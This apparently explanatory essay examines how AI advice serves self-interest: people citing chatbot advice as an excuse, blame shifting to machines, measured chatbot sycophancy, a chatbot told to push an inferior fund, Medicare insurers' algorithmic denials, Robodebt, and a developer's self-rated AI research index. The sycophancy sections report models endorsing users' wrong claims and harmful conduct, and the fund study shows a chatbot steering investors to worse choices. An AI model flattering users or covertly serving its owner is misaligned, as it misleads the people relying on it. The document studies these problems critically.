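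The more surprising result is that disclosing the source of the advice had no effect. People might have trusted a person more on a moral question, or treated an AI trained on millions of texts as a better guide to what most people do. Leib and colleagues had also considered that people might simply use advice as an excuse, which would work equally well from either source. Their results fit that explanation best. If that explanation is right, requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would do little to stop people from using their advice to justify what they already wanted to do.

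This experiment is now dated. It used GPT-J, a 2021 model, to produce one short text for each reader, whereas a current chatbot can respond to a user's doubts and fit its arguments to her situation. The screening also removed weak texts from both sources, so the study compared the better AI advice with the better human advice. It showed that even an early model could write an excuse that people would use, but it did not test how much more persuasive a conversation with a newer system would be.

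### Whom observers blame

If the warehouse and the farms flood, the director may say that she followed the system's plan. If she expects this defence to work, she has less reason to check the plan for possible harm beforehand.

Experiments involving only people suggest that delegating a decision can protect a person from punishment for it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), a participant could either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else. When the other person chose the unfair division, those who lost out punished mainly that person and largely spared the participant who had delegated.

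In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) found that people whose delegated decisions harmed others avoided punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine rather than a person. Someone who expects a decision to cause harm therefore has a reason to delegate it to a machine. Earlier work that Leib and colleagues cite also found that people share the blame for bad outcomes with AI systems.

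Kirchkamp and Strobel found no such relief in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), in which participants divided money jointly with either another person or a computer. Whether the partner was a person or a computer had no significant effect on how responsible or guilty participants felt, or on how selfishly they chose. These participants were judging themselves, and observers might have judged them differently. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had observers read about crashes involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made a mistake, observers blamed the human driver more than the machine.

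How much control a person kept may explain some of this disagreement. Someone who delegates a task is usually no longer involved when the harm occurs, while a driver could still have braked. A director who approves an automated advisor's plan is more like the driver, because the plan cannot proceed without her signature.

Even so, advice can partly protect the person who makes the final decision from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, observers judged doctors who followed it more favorably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected it and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection. The observers seem to have considered both the treatment the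 doctor gave and whether she had rejected the AI's advice. The doctor did not stand to profit from either dose, and observers might be less forgiving of a director with a bonus at stake.

Chan's experiment is the closest to her situation, because it let observers punish people who had a financial reason to follow the AI. Under the registered design, an observer could cut another participant's bonus by paying one cent for each dollar removed. Observers took the equivalent of 13.3 per cent of earnings from participants whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51 per cent higher for participants who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the risk score.

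Punishing cost Chan's observers almost nothing, so people who would have to spend time or money on a complaint might punish much less. Every participant the observers judged had used an AI, so there is no comparison to show whether a machine's advice reduced the penalties. The penalties suggest, however, that wilful ignorance protects a person's view of herself better than it protects her from punishment by others. The observers knew that the participant had turned down an explanation, whereas the farmers would first have to discover that the director could have asked.

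## Advisors that tell users what they want to hear

Unlike a planning system that gives everyone the same flood estimate, a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and that answer can depend on what the user seems to want. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. When a chatbot is sycophantic, a user with a stake in the outcome has no need to change an input or find fault with the advice, because the first answer is already the one they wanted.

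### How the agreement arises

If the operations director asks a chatbot, "We've found a site that would save us 10 million, what do you think?", her wording shows that she wants the warehouse, even though she doesn't say so.

Training can reward the chatbot for agreeing with users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree as well as to be accurate. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, note that earlier research mostly attributes this tendency to this method.

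Training on human preferences, the usual explanation for sycophancy, is probably not the whole cause. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. Some models endorsed a user's wrong sums that they could otherwise recognize as wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also disputes the usual explanation in its title.

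### What an approval is worth

The director may treat the chatbot's approval as a second opinion. How much that approval should change her mind depends on how often the chatbot approves bad plans.

Suppose half of the plans she considers are good. A careful advisor approves 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so 80 per cent of the plans it approves are good. A sycophantic advisor approves 98 per cent of the good plans and 95 per cent of the bad ones, so 98 ÷ (98 + 95), or 51 per cent, of the plans it approves are good.

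| Advisor | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Chance the plan is good after approval | Chance the plan is good after rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Sycophantic | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |

The sycophantic advisor's approval should raise the director's confidence in the plan from 50 to 51 per cent, but if she mistakes the advisor for a careful one, her confidence will rise to 80 per cent. Asking again makes her mistake worse. After three approvals she would be 98 per cent confident, when the right figure is 52 per cent even if the three answers are independent. A rejection would be much more informative, but this advisor rejects fewer than 4 plans in 100.

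If the chatbot simply repeats the opinion in her prompt, its approval contains no new information and she counts her own view twice.

### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisors endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was "48%" higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87 per cent, because the paper's chart plots differences from the human rate.

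That rate covers only the answers that explicitly took a side, which a typical model did on about 885 of the 3,027 requests. The other answers may still have encouraged people, because a chatbot that helps with a plan without questioning it seems to accept it. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the findings held when they also counted implicit endorsement.

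The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. When given statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct in 47 per cent of answers, again counting only those that took a side.

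Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table gives the differences between the two kinds of reply on seven-point scales.

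| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement | Willingness to repair the conflict, after endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

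Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. If the people who rate answers during training react the same way, their ratings will favour sycophancy. Many participants called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment endorsement had more effect on participants who thought its source was objective. Both findings fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

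Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but the AI label did not weaken the reply's effect. Neither did a neutral tone. Co-author Cinoo Lee says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions."

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition. They therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. No participant stood to earn money from being in the right, so the experiments did not test the effect of a financial stake.

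### Measurements on 2026 models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The most informative newer measurement is *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), which tested 18 models, including the leading ones as of August 2026. Botas and colleagues wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims. Some prompts sounded convinced of the claim and others sounded sceptical. Two other language models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim.

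The score is the slope of the answer's support for a claim on the user's apparent belief in it, multiplied by 100. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief makes no difference to the answer's support, and a score of 20 means the support changes a fifth as much as the belief does.

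The table illustrates the scores using a claim that a model would rate at 50 per cent for an undecided user. It shows how strongly the model's answer would support the claim if the user sounded 90 per cent sure.

| Model | Score in conversation | Support for the claim | Score under instruction | Support for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 65% | 70 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 59% | 65 | 81% |
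| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 58% | 34 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 54% | 18 | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 53% | 17 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 51% | 19 | 60% |

"Under instruction" means that the user assigned a task instead of asking a question. All 18 models deferred more when given a task. This matters for business plans because the director is more likely to write "Draft a board paper explaining why the flood risk is manageable" than to ask whether it is.

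Some of that deference is harmless, since a person preparing for a debate may want one-sided arguments. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered. Their example is a doctor who says a patient is in no serious danger and asks for a report supporting discharge. A good answer can still include the report, as long as it points out the doctor's doubtful assumption.

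The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. The instruction scores differed by 6 to 34 points depending on which of the two judging models the researchers used on its own. The test covers only single messages in English, so it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps arguing.

Simpler tests can make sycophancy look solved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found none in 22 of 24 combinations of recent model, prompting method and test, and attributes this to the tests having become too easy. On ten Reddit conflicts, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, still accepted the user's one-sided framing half the time with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Ten conflicts are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

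Models also differ in how they respond to distress. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested whether six commercial models would encourage people about to make a premature decision. Only Claude Opus became more cautious when the user sounded distressed. It asked one user whether their conviction came from wanting to go somewhere or from wanting to escape.

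### Influence without agreement

People do not always prefer an advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts family first, the replies might be as follows.

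| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares decision and reason | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer |
| Shares only the reason | Take the promotion | The money is how you will care for them in the long run |

Participants chose the advisor that shared their reason but recommended a different decision 40 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others. This preference was modest, since random choice would have given that advisor a third of the choices, and the two advisors that recommended the expected decision together received 60 per cent. The preference also weakened when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks.

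Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. Some participants may have wanted the promotion, in which case the "dissenting" advisor was agreeing with them. The study still suggests how to word unwelcome advice. A chatbot might be more likely to persuade the operations director by arguing that a flood would wipe out her savings than by appealing to fairness towards the farmers, though no participant had a bonus at stake.

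An advisor can use the same technique to argue for any recommendation. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, whatever the participant thought. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances while using the same evidence.

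With these personal arguments, 59.2 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent without them. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved more towards it, even though they thought the AI's advice was less correct.

By contrast, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues trusted the endorsing chatbot more. Personal arguments can apparently persuade people without pleasing them, so a company that monitors its chatbot through user ratings could miss this influence. However, the study by Rahman and colleagues may have been too small to detect a slight rise in trust. It also used stocks that were about equally good, so participants lost little by giving way.

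### Advisors that serve their owner

A chatbot's recommendation may also reflect what its owner wants. A bank can instruct its chatbot to promote the fund that earns the bank the most, and a customer who thinks flattery is the worst to expect from a chatbot may not check for this.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how well such a chatbot works. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to invest in a share index over six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

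For an investment of x per period, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. For someone investing 40, these are 34.6 and 33.0, so they should choose A. For someone investing 100, they are 89.2 and 91.2, so they should choose B. The funds are equal at an investment of about 66.7. The index's performance doesn't affect which fund is better, so every participant had one better fund regardless of their risk tolerance.

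The advisor was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The economists randomly assigned it to promote either the better or the worse fund. In one version it appeared as a neutral AI advisor. In another it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors learned that their choice would determine the bonus of another participant, who played the bank. A third group chatted with a human participant who earned a commission for steering them to a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund.

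| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of good choices fell by 29.3 percentage points. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, although the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 9 points in the chatbot's harmful influence. The human advisors were less persuasive than the chatbot, whether they steered people toward good or bad choices. A smaller group of advisors who said they did this work professionally came closer to the chatbot's persuasiveness but did not match it.

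Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank would gain from one choice but not which one, so they could not tell whether the chatbot was recommending the fund that would profit the bank or advising against it. A clearer warning might work better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in promoting them.

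Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose well, so a disclosure that made them ignore the chatbot entirely would only return them to that rate. When the economists asked the same model to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either one, it was right 99 per cent of the time. Investors would therefore gain far more from removing the instruction to promote a fund than from disclosing it.

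These investors had no reason to favour either fund beforehand. If the director had chosen a planning chatbot from a firm that also builds warehouses on flood plains, her bonus and the firm's profit would both depend on the same approval. The experiment did not test that case, but she would have even less reason than the investors to question the advice.

### Changing how the question is put

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to leave the user's preferred answer out of the prompt. Seo and colleagues tested this by asking 14 openly available models 42,000 factual questions, either alone or with a correct or incorrect opinion from the user. Every model did worst when the user suggested a wrong answer. Larger models were less affected by wrong suggestions, whereas the 2023 finding was that sycophancy grows with size.

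The wording that reduced accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to 28. Some of that fall may come from models taking the question literally, since a model that answers X has correctly reported what "we" think. Accuracy fell much less when the second "we" was replaced with "you". Telling the models that the answer was for a very important project barely changed their accuracy.

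A user who hides her opinion may get a less accurate answer, because correct suggestions made the models more accurate. Hiding an opinion suits a user with a reason to fool herself better than one with real expertise and no stake. It is also hard to hide an opinion completely. A request to draft a board paper in favour of the warehouse contains the preferred answer, and some chatbots keep information from earlier conversations. For example, ChatGPT introduced "financial memories" in June 2026, according to Rahman and colleagues.

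Another idea is to present the plan as a stranger's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared opinions in the first person with the same opinions attributed to someone else, such as a professor of computer science, and according to Seo and colleagues, the first-person versions produced more sycophancy. In Seo and colleagues' own tests, however, a wrong answer from "an expert in this area" misled models more than one the user said she believed. The director should therefore attribute the plan to someone with no credentials rather than to "an experienced logistics consultant". Both studies used questions with known answers, so neither shows how well the method works for business plans.

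The director can also ask for the case against the warehouse. But a chatbot that follows instructions will produce objections to any plan, even a good one, so getting objections is as uninformative as a sycophant's approval. She also can't rely on how convincing they sound, given how well the investment chatbot argued for the worse fund. The objections help only if she can check them, for instance by looking up whether the river barrier is on schedule.

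A stricter check is to submit the plan in two separate conversations, once as her own proposal and once as a rival department's proposal that she hopes to stop. If the advice changes with her apparent wishes, she should disregard it. If the chatbot approves the warehouse even when she sounds opposed, its approval is evidence that the plan is good. Suppose the sycophantic advisor in the earlier example is equally biased in the other direction and approves 5 per cent of good plans and 2 per cent of bad ones when the user sounds hostile. An approval then raises the chance that the plan is good from 50 to 71 per cent. She would have to report both answers, though, and a director who wants her bonus could show the board only the one she likes.

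## When the whole organisation gains

A director who shows the board only the chatbot's favourable answer is relying on nobody asking whether there was another. The board should ask, but its members may also gain from the warehouse, through the share price or their own bonuses. An employer that profits from a recommendation also employs the people who set the targets, hire the reviewers and hear the complaints.

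An organisation can favour a system's recommendations even if none of its staff reasons badly. Suppose a claims reviewer has an eight-hour day and a quota of 40 cases. Following the system's recommendation takes her 10 minutes, while overriding it takes 40 because she has to write a justification and find a supervisor to sign it. She has time for two overrides (38 × 10 + 2 × 40 = 460 minutes) but not three (490 minutes). If the system is wrong in 8 of the 40 cases, she has to let at least 6 mistakes through to meet her quota, however honest and skilled she is.

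If a company requires the long form only for overrides that cost it money, its records will show an acceptance gap. Paying the reviewer for accurate beliefs would not explain that gap, because she may already know which cases are wrong.

### Medicare insurers and care after hospital

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount to cover each member's care, so the insurer gains when a member uses less care. The fullest account of how this affects decisions is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it and are openly critical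 of the industry.

The savings are largest just after a hospital stay. In 2022 traditional Medicare spent an average of about $14,650 on a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, and about $1,907 on 30 days of home health visits. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but an insurer that sends a patient home instead probably saves roughly the difference. The insurer can refuse prior authorization, the approval needed before care begins, or end coverage during the stay.

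naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for several insurers and uses an algorithm called nH Predict. In court papers, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company describes it as a support tool that helps patients and staff to plan future care. The Senate investigators obtained one of its forecasts from June 2019, which projected from the experience of similar patients that a patient would need 16.6 days in a facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

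A forecast like this can be accurate for a group and still be a bad cut-off for payment. If 16.6 days was the median for similar patients, half of them needed longer, and an insurer that stopped paying for everyone at that point would cut those patients off too early.

The subcommittee also collected figures on how often each insurer refused admission to a skilled nursing facility.

| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
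| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000. Over the same years, its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent, and regulators collected just that overall figure.

The table gives little support for blaming the algorithm for the rise. Humana's denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019, although it had used naviHealth since 2017. CVS denied a larger share than UnitedHealthcare in every year. UnitedHealthcare also told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. The figures are better evidence that UnitedHealthcare changed how it handled these requests than that any one piece of software caused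 the change.

### What the insurers knew

In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed a different system, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the internal minutes, tests had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The stated reason for the increase was that the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. The committee tentatively approved the system the following month.

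The new denials may all have been correct. But human reviewers presumably also miss evidence in a patient's favour, and a fair test would count both kinds of error. Otherwise the company, like the retail manager, is checking unwelcome recommendations more thoroughly than welcome ones.

In December 2022 another UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. One employee said the aim was to get the decision right early, so that there would be no appeal and no reversal. But a model trained on appeals finds only the errors that people challenge. The company could correct all of those and still wrongly deny patients who were too ill or too confused to complain.

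CVS was more explicit about money. In a 2019 presentation it calculated that denying requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million the year before. It tested a model designed to approve as many requests as possible and found that the model threatened profits by approving requests that CVS thought should be denied. In 2022 its staff dropped a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS told the subcommittee that its technology could not issue a final denial. Its human reviewers could see the technology's recommendations, though CVS said it had not directed them to look.

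An organisation can raise its savings by choosing which cases to examine, without changing how it judges them. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of requests for care after hospital that CVS put through prior authorization grew by 57.5 per cent, while its membership grew by about 40 per cent. Its denial rates for nursing facilities were fairly steady, so an investigator who looked only for a rising rate would have missed this growth.

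Medical reviewers at Humana objected to a template that suggested hospice care as an alternative to a long-term hospital, partly because Medicare Advantage does not cover hospice. The medical directors removed the suggestion from letters to patients' doctors, but some training materials kept it. The subcommittee also points to a 54 per cent rise in Humana's denial rate for these hospitals between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed their cost. However, Humana had relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and the rate rose only from 57.3 per cent in 2019 to 61.4 per cent in 2022. The investigators found no evidence of how much Humana used automation in these denials.

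### Who could say no

On paper, UnitedHealth's procedure makes care harder to deny than to approve. UnitedHealth Group told the court that naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides. This is the reverse of the long override form, since the profitable decision, denial, needs a second person.

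How well the arrangement works depends on what the coordinators are rewarded for, because they choose which cases reach a physician. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's forecast, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For the patient with the forecast of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, individual stays could vary much more. Under either target, a coordinator would still have a reason to refer patients who stayed longer than predicted to a physician and to leave alone those who went home early.

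Patients can appeal, first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, an analysis of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 companies with about 86 per cent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. The reversal rate was 97 per cent for appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute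 care denials*.

The insurers themselves made these reversals, so an internal reviewer does not always side with her employer. But of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and won 17, and the other 83 stood. An insurer can grant most appeals and still keep most of the savings from its denials, as long as few patients appeal.

The 95 per cent is not an error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and they may send documents that the first reviewer never saw. The inspector general had earlier examined a sample of denials from 2019, appealed or not, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That sample covered all kinds of care, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them shows how little one can infer from appeals alone. Reversal rates were also much lower for more intensive care. The companion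 analysis, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives 36 per cent for long-term hospitals and 43 per cent for rehabilitation facilities.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had fractured his leg and ankle, is leading a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

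The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the complaint. It alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. If both figures are right, patients overturned fewer than 2 denials in every 1,000, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said in a statement that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and does not determine coverage, and that the suit has no merit (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

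The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims, so the case now depends on whether they did. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later but ordered the company to hand over much of the relevant evidence. The order covers the goals of nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected on post-hospital care, how care coordinators and physicians were paid, evaluated and disciplined, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or its overall profits.

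Pay records may matter more than the code in determining whether people used nH Predict to serve their own interests. The code could show how the tool calculates a 16.6-day stay, but it would not show what happened to a coordinator whose patient stayed for 25 days.

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts who would support a class action. The court had not yet certified a class when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

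### Individual review and a vendor's share of the savings

Medicare's rules address the danger that insurers will treat a forecast as a decision. In February 2024 the agency that runs the programme, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. Under rules that took effect that January, an insurer may refuse care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting.

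The subcommittee objects that CMS never explained how a reviewer who has seen the forecast should keep it from influencing her judgement. CMS also declined to make insurers report which software they had used in a decision, saying the effort would outweigh the benefit. Without that information, an auditor who finds a physician's signature on a denial cannot tell whether the physician examined the patient's records or just accepted the software's forecast. The inspector general studied denials from five months after the new rules took effect. The high reversal rate gives no sign that individual review had solved the problem, though it does not prove that insurers ignored the rules.

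In January 2026 CMS introduced a stronger financial incentive into traditional Medicare, which had seldom required prior authorization. In a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. CMS pays them a share of the spending they avert. If a company's share were 10 per cent, denying a $10,000 treatment would earn it up to $1,000, while approving the treatment would earn it nothing.

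CMS has included three safeguards. A licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse a request, though that clinician works for the vendor. Doctors can resubmit refused requests, and the vendor's payment also depends on measures of quality. Resubmission weakens the vendor's incentive to refuse, because a refusal that is later reversed saves no money. This effect is weakest when doctors give up after the first refusal, so the vendor would profit most from errors that nobody contests.

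### Robodebt

Nobody disputes what the system did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, whereas the insurers in the Medicare cases deny that a machine decided anything. A Royal Commission that could compel witnesses also established much of what officials knew, and its 2023 report is the main source for what follows.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments it believed people had received in error. The government itself stood to gain, because ministers wanted savings and the budget measures behind the scheme were expected to save about A$4.8 billion in total. The officials who designed the scheme worked for departments whose ministers had announced those savings in advance.

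The calculation divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. She reports her income correctly, but the system spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

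Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch would often ask employers for payslips. The scheme left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with records several years old. It only loosely fits the term automated advisor, since for many debts no official checked the figure before the letter went out. Officials could instead accept or reject the method as a whole, and they had several chances to reject it.

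Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that raising debts from averaged income did not fit the law. An early briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 omitted that warning and said no legislation was needed. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why the advice had changed. He rejects the finding and says he was entitled to rely on his department.

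Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, said her failure to correct the proposal was an oversight. The commission rejected this and concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because she knew that the minister wanted it and that the savings depended on averaging. On that finding, her silence was not motivated reasoning, because she had not persuaded herself that the scheme was lawful.

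Others did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government could have appealed to get a ruling that settled the matter for everyone, but it accepted the individual losses, the decisions went unpublished, and the scheme continued. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

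When the department quietly loses to the few people who appeal, everyone who doesn't appeal still pays, just as with an insurer. This is also institutional wilful ignorance. A draft opinion did not oblige the department to act, as a final opinion or a ruling from a higher court would have.

In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later refunded about A$750 million and cancelled the unpaid debts. In 2020 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, and the judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission published its evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. According to the commission,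 the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved, before that last settlement.

The loss is a reason to use the phrase "the organisation gains" carefully. The Australian government as a whole lost heavily, but the people who proposed and defended the scheme gained from the promise of savings. The budget included those savings years before anyone had to show that the debts were real.

### AI developers that assess themselves

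A company that develops AI has a stake in what people believe about its products, and it now uses those products, among other tools, to assess them. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an index of how much of its research AI had taken over. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

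A rater that credits Claude with too much work could inflate the figure. If Claude led 20 per cent of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 7.5 per cent of the rest, the index would show 26 per cent (20 + 0.075 × 80). But a constant error of that size cannot explain the rise, because it would have put the February figure at more than 7 per cent. If the same model rated both months in the same way, and the work had not become harder to classify, most of the increase is probably real. Outsiders could check this by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

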